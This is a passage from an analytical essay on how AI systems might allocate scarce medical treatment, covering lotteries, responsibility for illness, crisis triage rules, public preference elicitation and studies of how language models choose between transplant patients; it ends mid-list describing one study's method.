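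$$0.5 \times 200 + 0.5 \times 100 = 150 \text{ QALYs},$$

compared with 200 under the sum. The system could achieve the same without staking everything on one toss, by treating 50 people drawn at random from A and five from B. Each person's chance would still be 50%, but five people in B would be certain to live.

The philosopher John Broome gave an influential defence of lotteries. When two patients each have a claim to the only dose of a drug, one claim must go unmet, but giving that patient a chance of getting the dose partly respects the claim. Broome thought stronger claims should get proportionally better chances. Vredenburgh (2025), in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, uses this argument against algorithms that treat everyone above a cut-off score and nobody below it. She argues that such a cut-off is fair only if everyone above it has an equally strong claim and everyone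 below it has none.

Proportional chances can produce a smaller expected gain in QALYs than equal chances. Measured in QALYs, each claim in B is five times as strong as each claim in A. To give B five times the chance within the budget, the system would treat each member of B with probability 5/6 and each member of A with probability 1/6. The expected gain falls to 117 QALYs.

Most philosophers who write on the subject would use lotteries only to break ties. Brad Hooker imagines a medicine that could save either one person's life or another person's little finger. It seems wrong to risk the first person's life by holding a lottery, even if the second person had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning. Broome's view allows for this, because he treats fairness as one reason among several and accepts that a large enough loss of benefit can outweigh it. But this defence then gives little guidance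 on when to hold a lottery. The public also seems unwilling to give up lives for equal chances. In a survey that Savulescu describes, only two of 109 people would toss a coin to decide whether to save one life or five.

The case for lotteries is stronger when nobody knows whose claim is better. A doctor who can't tell which of two patients has the better claim will recognise a tie, but an AI system that scores them at 0.8312 and 0.8309 will always rank one first, even if its margin of error is a hundred times the difference. If many hospitals use the same system, the same patient can lose at all of them. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) therefore recommends some randomness both when claims are known and when they are uncertain. Random allocation can also produce better data. Das describes researchers who used the earlier random placement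 of refugee families to learn which cities would suit new arrivals. In a hospital, random allocation would help reveal when patients had been wrongly refused treatment.

*Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) describes a lottery run by a Pennsylvania health system. In December 2021, the system had 450 doses of a drug to prevent COVID-19 in people with weak immune systems. More than 200,000 of its patients might have qualified, so it limited the first draw to the 10,834 at highest risk. It identified them from its own records because waiting for patients or doctors to ask could have worsened existing inequalities. People from the most deprived neighbourhoods got two entries, and everyone else got one.

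About 7.3% of the patients from deprived neighbourhoods won a dose, compared with 3.5% of other patients. Those from deprived neighbourhoods made up 29% of the winners but would have made up about 17% in an unweighted draw. A reserve could have guaranteed them a fixed share of the doses in advance. But only 125 of the 450 winners received the drug. Another 181 declined it, and 86 didn't answer repeated phone calls. Of the 41 Black patients who won, only three received it, compared with 118 of 402 white patients. The lottery did not ensure equal access to treatment, even though it was well designed and the health system had offered transport and set up 22 clinics.

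### Patients responsible for their illness

None of the rules so far depends on why a patient is ill, but luck egalitarians think the cause can matter. As *From Sufficient Health to Sufficient Responsibility* explains, they distinguish brute luck, such as a childhood illness, from option luck, the result of a risk someone chose to take. They usually hold that it is unjust for people to be worse off than others because of brute luck, but not necessarily because of their own choices. A smoker with lung disease might then have a weaker claim to treatment than someone who inherited the same disease.

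This is different from predicting that a patient will drink again after a transplant, which concerns how much good a liver will do. Here the two patients have the same prospects and differ only in whether they are to blame for their illness. The effect on the objective can still be large. If the members of A had caused their own illness and the designers gave their QALYs a weight below 0.5, the system would treat B first.

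The best-known objection to luck egalitarianism is that it abandons people in need. Elizabeth Anderson imagined an uninsured driver who causes a crash by making an illegal turn. The ambulance crew leave the driver to die at the roadside because the crash was the driver's own fault. Few people would call that just. *Why a responsibility sensitive healthcare system is not disrespectful* describes two replies. Kristin Voigt argues that fairness is only one value among several, so concern for the driver can outweigh it. Shlomi Segall argues that everyone has a right to basic care, and that responsibility should affect only care beyond that.

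Both replies support saving the driver, because an ambulance has already arrived. They are less useful when there is one liver and two patients who will die without it, since no guarantee of basic care can save them both. But the objection is also weaker in that case, because someone will go without the liver whatever the hospital does. Choosing the patient who took no risks therefore doesn't abandon anyone who could have been saved without making someone else worse off.

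Responsibility is also hard to establish. Suppose smoking raises the risk of a disease from 1% to 3%. A third of the smokers who get it would have got it anyway, and nobody can tell which ones. A rule that gave all smokers with the disease lower priority would punish one in three for brute luck. Many of the others started smoking as teenagers, or in families where everyone smoked.

Policymakers could hold people responsible for risky choices before they fall ill, for instance by taxing cigarettes, or afterwards, by giving ill smokers lower priority for treatment. Björk, Helgesson and Juth (2020), in *Better in theory than in practise*, argue that both approaches fail by luck egalitarianism's own standards. A tax charges someone who became addicted at 13 as much as someone who chose to start at 40. Lower priority affects only the smokers who become ill, though the healthy ones took the same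 risk. The tax has the advantage that it doesn't refuse anyone treatment.

*On the person in personal health responsibility* reports another objection, that medical care should depend on what people need, not what they morally deserve. That seems the better principle for an AI system. With access to shopping, driving and fitness records, it could score every patient for blame, but the scores would mostly reflect whose habits leave a record. Skiing injuries and unpaid overtime also come from choices, but drinkers and smokers are much more likely to lose treatment.

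### Should the rule change in a crisis?

Hospitals usually give priority to the sickest patients, but under many emergency plans they try to save as many lives as possible. New York's 2015 guidelines for a flu pandemic gave priority to the patients whom a ventilator was most likely to save. In 2026 the economists Federico Echenique, Teddy Mekonnen and M. Bumin Yenmez proposed a formula for this change in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*. The formula moves towards the utilitarian sum as overall welfare falls and towards maximin as it rises.

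A simple switch between the two rules can contradict itself. Suppose a ventilator doubles a patient's chance of survival, which is otherwise 10% for a vulnerable patient and 50% for a stronger one. A hospital has one ventilator and one patient of each kind. Under the sum, the stronger patient gets it, and the average chance of survival becomes 55%. Under maximin, the vulnerable patient gets it, and the lowest chance becomes 20%. Now suppose the hospital uses the sum in a crisis, when welfare is below 40%, and maximin otherwise, with welfare measured as the average chance under the sum and the lowest chance under maximin. If it uses the sum, welfare is 55%, so it should have used maximin. If it uses maximin, welfare is 20%, so it should have used the sum.

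The paper avoids this by making the rule and the level of welfare fit each other. Let $m$ be the average chance of survival under a policy and $\ell$ the lowest. In the simplest version, the policy's welfare $v$ is the number that satisfies

$$v = (1 - v)\,m + v\,\ell, \quad \text{so} \quad v = \frac{m}{1 + m - \ell}.$$

When $v$ is low, nearly all the weight is on the average, and as $v$ rises, more weight moves to the worst-off patient. The planner calculates $v$ for each policy and chooses the one with the highest value. The table applies this to 100 patients and 60 ventilators, with the same chances of survival as before.

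| Vulnerable patients | Expected survivors, stronger patients first | Expected survivors, vulnerable patients first | Policy with the higher $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76 | 72 | Vulnerable first (0.474 to 0.458) |
| 30 | 68 | 56 | Stronger first (0.430 to 0.412) |

With 20 vulnerable patients, the two policies tie at 60 ventilators. With 50, the rule treats stronger patients first and leaves all 20 vulnerable patients without a ventilator, even though there are enough for all 20. The expected number of survivors is then 67 instead of 59.

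The paper shows that a rule of this kind can be consistent, but this doesn't justify stricter triage. Under its main axiom, a society that prefers an unequal outcome to an equal one must still prefer it when everyone's welfare shrinks in proportion. Anyone who thinks the weakest need more protection in a disaster will reject that axiom. The paper also analyses the opposite axiom, which produces a rule that gives more priority to the worst off as welfare falls. It gives real examples of that pattern too, such as Indonesia directing scholarships to its poorest students during the 1997 financial crisis.

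The shift towards the sum comes partly from using the single lowest chance of survival. When there are fewer ventilators than vulnerable patients, at least one of those patients must go without, so $\ell$ is 10% whatever the planner does. Treating some of the other vulnerable patients then raises only the average, and treating stronger patients always raises it more. A prioritarian who gave every vulnerable patient's survival a high enough weight would keep treating them first, however scarce ventilators became.

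Hospitals could also change their behaviour in a crisis without changing their values. On a normal day, treating the sickest first does little harm, because the other patients can safely wait an hour. In a disaster, patients who wait may never be treated, so the same order leads to many more deaths. A utilitarian could support both practices, and so could a prioritarian who gave the worst off only moderate priority.

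After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, floods cut off Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans and its power failed. The staff first evacuated the patients who could walk and left the critically ill until last, reasoning that the sickest had the "least to lose". Many in the last group had do-not-resuscitate orders, which record what patients want if their heart stops but don't show whether they want to be rescued from a flood. An emergency can justify using limited transport to save more people, but it also makes hasty judgements like this one more likely and harder to correct.

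An AI system that used the paper's rule would decide how far to favour the stronger patients based on its own estimate of welfare. If it underestimated how well patients would do, it could abandon the most vulnerable when there was no crisis. The rule would also treat a shortage caused by a flood the same as one caused by a government that had bought too few ventilators.

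## Learning the weights from the public

When a rule gives some patients priority, someone has to decide how much. Philosophers disagree about this, so some computer scientists propose asking the public. People compare imaginary patients or policies, and a statistical model turns their answers into weights.

### Weights for a kidney exchange

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, worked through the whole process for kidney exchanges, which serve patients who have a willing donor with an unsuitable kidney. Two patients, Ana and Ben, can swap donors if each one's donor suits the other. Software searches the pool for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants. Sometimes several sets tie, for instance when Ana could swap with either Ben or Carl, and the standard software picks one arbitrarily. The researchers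 wanted to use public judgment to break these ties.

The researchers began by asking 100 online workers which facts about a patient a kidney policy morally ought and ought not to consider. After discarding facts that the US system already used, they kept the three most popular: age (80 mentions for, 10 against), health behaviour such as diet and drug use (53 to 5), and general health (44 to 9). Having dependants came fourth, at 18 to 5. The instructions had given age as an example, which probably raised its count.

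The researchers then gave each attribute two values, which made eight imaginary patients and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people chose who should get the kidney in every pair. To turn these 8,092 choices into scores, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each patient $i$ a score $p_i$ such that

$$P(i \text{ is chosen over } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Skin cancer in remission | Score |
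|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | no | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | yes | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | no | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | no | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | yes | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | yes | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | no | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | yes | 0.003 |

The scores measure how widely people agree, not how much more one patient matters than another. If nine people in ten prefer one patient, that patient gets nine times the other's score, even if all nine thought it was a close call. Respondents also never compared saving two patients of one kind with saving three of another. Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only to break ties. Their software first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that reach this number.

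In simulations of five years of matching, the software found a donor for about 62% of patients whether or not it used the scores. Without the scores, all eight kinds of patient had roughly that chance, but with them, the software matched patients from the top row of the table nearly twice as often as those from the bottom row. Almost all of the change was among pairs that were hard to match because the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB. Other pairs usually found a swap either way. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order made very little difference, so the public's ranking mattered far more than the exact numbers.

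The researchers call this a proof of concept and advise against using their weights in a real exchange. Online workers may not represent the public, and a real policy would need input from patients, donors and hospital staff.

### Comparing outcomes instead of patients

Official bodies already do something similar. In 2022, the US transplant network (OPTN) had 431 people from "across the transplant community" compare the factors that might decide who gets a kidney (OPTN, 2022). A committee then chose which policies to simulate. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US used this kind of exercise to inform its current rules for allocating lungs.

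They object that such exercises should collect people's views on ends, not means. Someone might favour one patient over another without realising that a rule based on this choice would lead to more deaths on the waiting list. In their own study, they asked people to compare whole systems for allocating hearts. In one comparison, the second system had 692 fewer deaths on the waiting list each year, but gave 55 fewer transplants to people from deprived communities.

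The 26 participants, all recruited through academic communities, answered about 40 questions each. On average, they put 37% of the weight on years of life gained per heart and 28% on surviving the first year on the list. They put 9% on access for people from deprived communities. The researchers then trained a policy to pursue these goals and tested it on records from 2019. The policy raised the predicted gain to 10.1 years per heart, from 4.5 in a simulation of the current US rules, and raised the transplant rate for people from deprived communities from 59% to 66%.

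This clearly improves on pairing patients because participants can see the consequences they are choosing. But the researchers and their clinical advisers chose the six outcomes that people could weigh, and quality of life was not one of them.

### When people change their answers

Surveys usually ask each question once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people about the same pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, participants almost never changed their minds about easy cases, but in three controversial cases, 12–14% of answers went against the person's usual choice. Only five of the 52 participants were consistent throughout. People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, and they wavered most when their other answers implied that the two patients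 had nearly equal claims, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found a similar range, 6–20%, among 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Some participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on, while others kept changing how much weight they gave each fact. Models trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. A language model fine-tuned on everyone's pooled answers predicted individuals' answers less well than these personal models did.

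People can also change their minds when asked to explain a choice. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two people did so about whether a patient's dependants should count. Other people may have no preference to report. Earlier kidney surveys did not allow for this because they recorded only strict preferences, but *Indecision Modeling* (2020) examines it.

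When the system uses a fixed weight, a small change in that weight can have a large effect. In the three-group example, the system switches from group A to group B once B's QALYs count more than twice as much as A's. A person whose answers imply a weight of 1.8 on Monday and 2.2 on Thursday has hardly changed their mind, but the difference determines whether the system saves ten people in group B or lets them die.

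Surveying more people helps if the changes are random. Suppose 60% of the public lean towards B, 40% lean towards A, and everyone answers against their leaning 15% of the time. A large survey will then show about 57% for B (0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15), a smaller majority but still the right one. With only 26 respondents, there is a roughly 30% chance that the survey will show no majority for B. But a larger sample doesn't help if tiredness or a news story pushes everyone in the same direction.

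Keswani and colleagues ask which preference an AI system should follow when someone's answers change. The later answer should replace the earlier one if the person has thought harder, but not if they were tired. Participants who came to rely on fewer facts could have done so for either reason, and their choices alone don't show which. Designers would also have to ask people for their reasons.

Until they know, designers could treat a learned weight as a range. If one patient ranks first at a weight of 1.8 and another at 2.2, the system could treat them as tied and leave the decision to a lottery or a doctor. Designers should also set a date for asking the public again, because a weight that was accurate in 2026 could be out of date by 2036.

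### Two arguments from two Baums

Seth Baum and Kevin Baum, two different researchers, have both criticised the idea that designers can avoid ethical choices by asking the public. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that society has no single view waiting for an AI system to discover. The result depends on three decisions:

- **Standing** is about whose views to include. The kidney-exchange study used online workers, the official kidney exercise used the transplant community, and the heart study used academics.
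- **Measurement** is about how to find out what those people think. Seth Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people value the future compared with the present. The studies found yearly discount rates from −6%, which makes later benefits more important than present ones, to infinity, which makes them worthless. Part of the difference came from how researchers asked. A health service that took its rate from one study might count a young patient's later decades in full, and with a rate from another it might ignore them.
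- **Aggregation** is about how to combine the answers. The heart study averaged them. Its average weight on access for patients who are biologically hard to match was 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Since no weight could be below zero, a few people must have cared about this far more than the rest. A median would probably have given these patients less.

Designers can't leave these decisions to the AI, because the decisions determine how the AI would work out what the public wants. The public could vote on who should have standing, but someone would first have to decide who takes part in that vote. In the US, for example, men made the decision that gave women the right to vote.

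Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) build on this argument in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. They distinguish combining the considerations that matter in a decision, such as need and fairness, from combining different people's opinions about it. They argue that combining opinions only moves the moral choices somewhere else, often where they are harder to see, though developers often hope it will spare them from weighing the considerations themselves.

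For example, people in the kidney survey ranked a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily below a 30-year-old light drinker who had had skin cancer. Some may have blamed the heavy drinker, while others may have expected the new kidney to fail sooner. A hospital might accept the second reason and reject the first, but the heavy drinker's score of 0.103 combines them. People would demand a justification if a designer wrote a rule giving heavy drinkers a tenth of the usual priority, but a designer who learned nearly the same number from a survey could answer that the public had chosen it.

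### How a majority can refuse treatment

Suppose a health service lets its patients decide by majority vote whether to treat group A or group B, and everyone votes for their own treatment. Group A wins by 100 votes to 10. The vote doesn't reflect how much each person stands to gain, but this seems to do no additional harm here because the utilitarian sum also favours A. In the second row of the table, the gain for each member of A falls to 0.1 QALYs, an improvement of 0.01 in health score for ten years, and everything else stays the same.

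| Gain per person in A | Total gain if A is treated | Total gain if B is treated | Choice under the sum | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 QALYs | 200 | 100 | A | A, by 100 to 10 |
| 0.1 QALYs | 10 | 100 | B | A, by 100 to 10 |

A hundred people have now voted for a barely noticeable benefit, and ten people will die as a result. Political theorists call this the tyranny of the majority. Adding up votes can therefore harm a minority more than adding up welfare would.

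People don't always vote selfishly, and most people who answer surveys about organ allocation are not waiting for an organ. But a minority can also lose because other people view it unfavorably. In surveys that Savulescu describes, the public preferred saving people without disabilities to saving people with them.

Other voting methods have their own problems. Imagine three committee members who rank three policies:

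| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sickest first | Youngest first | Lottery |
| 2 | Youngest first | Lottery | Sickest first |
| 3 | Lottery | Sickest first | Youngest first |

By two votes to one, the committee prefers "sickest first" to "youngest first", "youngest first" to a lottery, and a lottery to "sickest first". If it votes between two policies and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the policy.

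The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this difficulty is general. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too; the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two; and no single person's ranking always prevails. Designers who combine rankings of three or more policies therefore have to decide which condition to give up. Arrow's theorem doesn't explain why B loses to A, because majority voting meets all three conditions when there are only two options.

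Arrow's theorem is about rankings, so designers could avoid it by asking people how strongly they feel. This could also help B, whose members have far more at stake. But designers would then need a way to compare how strongly different people feel, and people could exaggerate. Seth Baum adds that some people hold values they refuse to trade against anything else. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik discuss another option, based on the economist Amartya Sen's idea that some matters should be left to particular individuals whatever the group prefers. In triage, this could mean giving a veto to a doctor or to someone who represents the patients affected.

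### The case for asking the public

Despite these problems, there is a good case for asking the public. Someone has to choose the weights, and a software company has no special authority to do so. *CRISPR, APGAR and Cancer Screening* argues that decisions about medical technology always involve values as well as facts, and that in a democracy those values should ultimately come from the public. Patients may also find it easier to accept being refused treatment under a rule that people like them helped write.

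This argument supports giving the public a say without requiring designers to copy survey results into the system's objective. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) take this position in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, where they argue that policymakers should not disregard public preferences or let them set policy directly.

Their method adapts John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which a person compares their judgments about particular cases with general moral theories and revises whichever seems less well supported until the two fit together. In the collective version, the judgments come from the public, through surveys or citizens' juries. Savulescu uses this method to defend saving the greater number of lives, which the public and utilitarianism both support. People behind a veil of ignorance would also support it,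 because each would be more likely to survive.

Savulescu and Dominic Wilkinson applied this approach to ventilators during the pandemic. The one compulsory step in their procedure favours patients whose chance of survival would rise most with a ventilator and who would need it for the shortest time. Optional steps, such as a lottery or priority for the young, can follow. Anyone who disagrees can see which step to change, which isn't possible with a score learned from thousands of choices.

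John Harris rejects using such surveys. He calls it "outrageous in the extreme" to let sampled preferences decide who is saved, and thinks moral theory alone should guide policy. Savulescu replies that philosophers don't agree on a theory.

### Who does the filtering?

This method is hard to apply to the public's preference for saving people without disabilities. Both QALY maximisation and Peter Singer's veil-of-ignorance argument support that preference, so it would pass if the method simply counted the theories in its favour. But Savulescu sees a strong case for treating many disabled patients equally, so someone has to judge which reasons are stronger. He admits that it is "not exactly clear" how to decide whether a theory or a public judgment should give way.

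The same method could also produce different rules in different countries. Savulescu notes that the preference for saving younger people is absent in some East Asian societies.

In practice, experts have done the filtering. Freedman and colleagues decided to stop after the third attribute, a committee chose which kidney policies to simulate, and two philosophers decided which step of the ventilator procedure was compulsory. These decisions may all have been sensible, but the people who made them had more influence than anyone who answered a survey.

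The survey's results need some filtering because otherwise a majority's prejudice could shape the system's objective directly. An accountable public body seems better placed to do this than researchers or a software company. It should include people from the groups most likely to lose treatment, and it should publish the results before changing them. If the public gives heavy drinkers a tenth of the usual priority and the body raises this to a half, patients should be able to see both numbers and the reason for the change.

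## How language models choose between patients

When a public body publishes the weight it gives each factor, patients can see how much heavy drinking or old age counts against them. Language models come with no such list, but most will name a patient if asked which of two should get a kidney. Researchers try to infer the models' priorities from these answers. They write short invented cases, called vignettes, put each one to a model many times, and look at which facts change the choice. Companies have released newer models since these tests.

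### Pairs of kidney patients

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, questions from earlier human surveys. The main test had 14 questions, each about a pair of patients who differed in one or more of age, daily drinks and number of dependants. Each model answered every question 60 times.

Like most people, the models generally preferred younger patients and lighter drinkers. They were less predictable about dependants. Most people favoured the patient with more dependants, while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually favoured the one with fewer. The models' answers also varied far less than people's. About 17% of human answers went against the majority choice, compared with 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B.

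Another test used the eight imaginary patients from Freedman and colleagues' survey. People had ranked a healthy 30-year-old heavy drinker above a healthy 70-year-old light drinker, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked the light drinker higher. Some models decided almost every comparison on a single fact. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the lighter drinker, regardless of the patients' other differences.

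The models agreed with people least in cases where people disagreed with each other. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours a patient would work afterwards, and less to time spent waiting. A patient who had waited for years would therefore be less likely to be chosen by these models than by the public.

When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it for all kinds of pairs of patients, but the models rarely did. Other wordings, such as "I need more information", made little difference.

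A near-certain answer doesn't always reflect a settled view about the patients. When the researchers asked each question in a new conversation, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preferred patient in five of the 14 pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro changed none. Also in new conversations, if one patient was young and drank heavily and the other was old and drank little, with the same general health, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose whichever one the question called Patient A.

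### Training models on people's choices

Dickerson and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. They trained four small open models on the first 30 of 40 choices from each of 132 people and tested them on the last ten. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the best model, Qwen 3 14B, from 58% to 77%, and from 45% to 66% when people could also choose to flip a coin.

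A decision tree, a much simpler program that applies a series of yes-or-no tests, scored 78% and 64% after training on the same data. The language model's wider knowledge therefore gave it little or no advantage. No program could have predicted every answer, because people disagreed and the models had no information about who was answering.

Fine-tuning taught the models to flip coins, but they usually did so in different cases than people did. More than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. A hospital that used such a model to flag hard cases would get many false alarms and miss most of the cases that people found hard.

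### Responsible, but not penalised

Models behave very differently when the only question is whether a patient is to blame. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Seven ran both with and without a thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, making 19 configurations.

In the vignettes, two patients need the same kidney, and one of them has drunk heavily, misused drugs, smoked or eaten badly. One set of questions was about how responsible this patient was. Another was about who should get the kidney, given that this patient had stopped the harmful behaviour, was unlikely to start again, and would do as well after a transplant as the other patient. The human answers came from an earlier survey.

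| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Is the patient responsible for the behaviour? (1–5) | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| Is the patient responsible for the illness? (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| Is the patient responsible for not getting the kidney? (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.37 |
| Is it unfair to decide on the basis of the behaviour? (1–7) | 3.90 | 5.61 |
| Share who chose to decide randomly | about 29% | 82.6% |

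About two-thirds of people (67.6%) gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful behaviour. Models with thinking mode on did so 9.4% of the time, and the others did so 24.7% of the time. Two exceptions were Llama 4 Scout, which almost always chose the patient without the behaviour, and GPT-5.4-mini, which chose the patient with the behaviour in about a fifth of its answers.

The models also rated patients as less responsible for their illness when they could not easily have known the risk. The average rating fell from 5.07 out of 7 to 2.08, while people's average varied by only 0.41 across the same conditions. Being told by another person or an AI agent that the behaviour was safe had much the same effect as having no information. Making this allowance would help patients from places with poor health information, but a model could do so in practice only if it knew what each patient had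 been able to find out years earlier.

The models also preferred random choice in vignettes about lung cancer and hip replacement, and when the researchers replaced "decide randomly" with "flip a coin". The preference weakened from 83% of answers to 64% when the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, so some of the models' consistency came from seeing many similar cases in a row.

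### Why one study found few lotteries and the other many

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast to how the patients differ. In the study by Dickerson and colleagues, patients differ in facts such as age and dependants, which models treat as good reasons to prefer one of them. In the newer study, the patients differ only in blame, and the models refuse to act on it.

This explanation is incomplete, because some of the earlier pairs differed only in how much the patients drank, and the models still tended to choose the lighter drinker. The most likely reason is that those questions did not rule out a medical difference, so a model could take heavy drinking as a sign that the new kidney would fail sooner. The newer vignettes prevented that inference by giving both patients the same prospects.

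The hip replacement cases support this reading. In these cases, smoking did not cause the illness but made infection after surgery more likely. Without thinking mode, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the non-smoker in 85% of them, although it had always chosen randomly in the kidney and lung cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the non-smoker in 73%, up from 33% in the kidney cases. But most models did not change much, so the average difference was not statistically significant.

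The two studies also have only one model in common, Llama 3.3 70B. Newer models may simply be more willing to use a lottery. Giving both sets of vignettes to the same models could settle the question.

In either case, the newer result doesn't mean that language models would often choose between hospital patients by lottery, because real patients almost always differ in age, prognosis or something else that models treat as relevant. The models in the earlier study chose decisively between patients who differed by only one drink a day.

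### Steady answers where doctors disagree

Doctors also have to choose between options that each sacrifice something important. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces VALUEPRISM, a set of 50 such dilemmas. In one, a very premature baby on a ventilator has severe bleeding in the brain. Her parents want treatment to continue, while several clinicians worry that the procedures are out of proportion to any benefit.

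Twenty-five US doctors each answered every case once. In January 2026 the researchers gave each case to 12 models ten times each, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The doctors often disagreed, and in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70% of them chose the same option. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in about 80% of cases, and it was no less consistent in the cases where the doctors disagreed.

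On average, the models' written answers mentioned 86% of the values on each side before recommending one option. A patient who read such an answer could reasonably think the decision was close, even though the model would make the same recommendation almost every time.

To estimate priorities, the researchers labelled how each option affected four principles of medical ethics: respecting the patient's wishes (autonomy), doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. They then fitted

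$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \sum_v w_v\,\Delta_{i,v},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers that chose the first option in case $i$, $\Delta_{i,v}$ is how much better that option serves principle $v$ than the other option does, and $w_v$ is the weight on the principle. After the researchers rescaled the weights to add up to 100%, the doctors as a group put 43.7% on autonomy. GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro put only 6–13% on it. The other eight models fell within the range of individual doctors.

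These weights are less reliable than the finding about consistency. When doctors labelled the options again, pairs of doctors agreed on an average of only 59% of labels, and the new labels changed the top principle for six of the 12 models. Few of the dilemmas concern scarcity alone, so the study is better evidence of how models advise patients than of how they would divide a budget.

### One model, many patients

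Each doctor might be just as consistent as a model if asked the same question ten times. In the kidney surveys, people mostly kept to their usual answer even in controversial cases. Comparing a group of doctors with repeated answers from one model is still useful, because patients don't all see the same doctor, but millions of them could consult the same model.

Suppose 10,000 patients face the same decision, and doctors split 60 to 40 on what to recommend. If each patient sees a different doctor, about 4,000 get the less popular recommendation. If they all ask a model that always gives the same answer, either all of them get the less popular recommendation or none do.

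Uniform answers have the advantage that treatment no longer depends on which doctor is on duty. But a patient who disagrees with the advice gains nothing by asking the same model at another hospital. If the model is wrong about some type of patient, it also repeats the mistake at every hospital, and the mistake is harder to find because no hospital treats those patients differently.

Chandak and colleagues found no evidence that the 12 models varied less than the doctors did. The risk therefore comes mainly from relying on one model. Hospitals could consult several, but someone would have to decide which models to include and what to do when they disagree. If a health service buys only one model, its purchasing department may decide how much patients' wishes count, perhaps without realising it.

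### Rare diseases and the meaning of fairness

Treatments for rare diseases can cost millions of dollars per patient, so paying for one person's treatment often leaves less money for others. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, on 208 vignettes about such diseases. GPT-4.1 wrote the first drafts of the vignettes, and six people with medical or biomedical backgrounds reviewed them. Each vignette offered two options that served different principles, and the models had to answer with a single letter.

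Every model favoured justice over the other principles. When one option represented justice, the models chose it 57% (Qwen3 14B) to 70% (DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-20B) of the time. Zhao and colleagues divided these options into four types: helping those in greatest need, correcting disadvantage, distributing resources equally, and doing the most good overall. Equal distribution made up the largest part of the models' choices. The researchers conclude that the models give too little weight to how ill patients are.

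That conclusion depends heavily on what counts as equal distribution. The study defines it by whether an expensive therapy is justifiable when it uses a disproportionate share of a limited budget, which is closer to a limit on spending per person than to equal shares. Such a limit would count against group B, because treating one of its members takes a tenth of the budget, ten times as much as treating someone in A. But a utilitarian could refuse the same therapy because the money would do more good elsewhere, so choosing the cheaper option doesn't show that a model prefers equality to benefit. The result may also partly reflect how often each type of justice appeared among the options.

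The models' choices varied with who was making the decision. For three GPT models, the odds of choosing the option that respected the patient's wishes were 5.7 times as high when an individual decided as when a committee did. That increase would raise a 30% chance to about 71%. Choices were almost the same across the 11 models.

The decision-maker's identity may not have caused this, because the researchers only recorded who decided in each vignette and did not vary it, and committees mostly faced different dilemmas from families. Of the GPT models' 357 answers to cases that offered a justice option and identified the decision-maker, 324 involved a committee. If the decision-maker's identity did cause this, a family and a hospital committee could get opposite advice about the same child. A better test would keep the story the same and change only who decides. The study also has no human answers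 for comparison, so it can't show whether doctors or committees would have chosen differently.

### Exchange rates between lives

The kidney studies compare one patient with another, so they can't show how many people of one kind a model would give up to save one of another. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, estimated such exchange rates by varying the numbers. Their method has four steps:

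1. They describe two states of the world, each involving some number of people from a country, and ask the model which it prefers. It must answer A or B.
2. They ask again with the options in the opposite order and combine the answers, so that a habit of choosing the first option cancels out.
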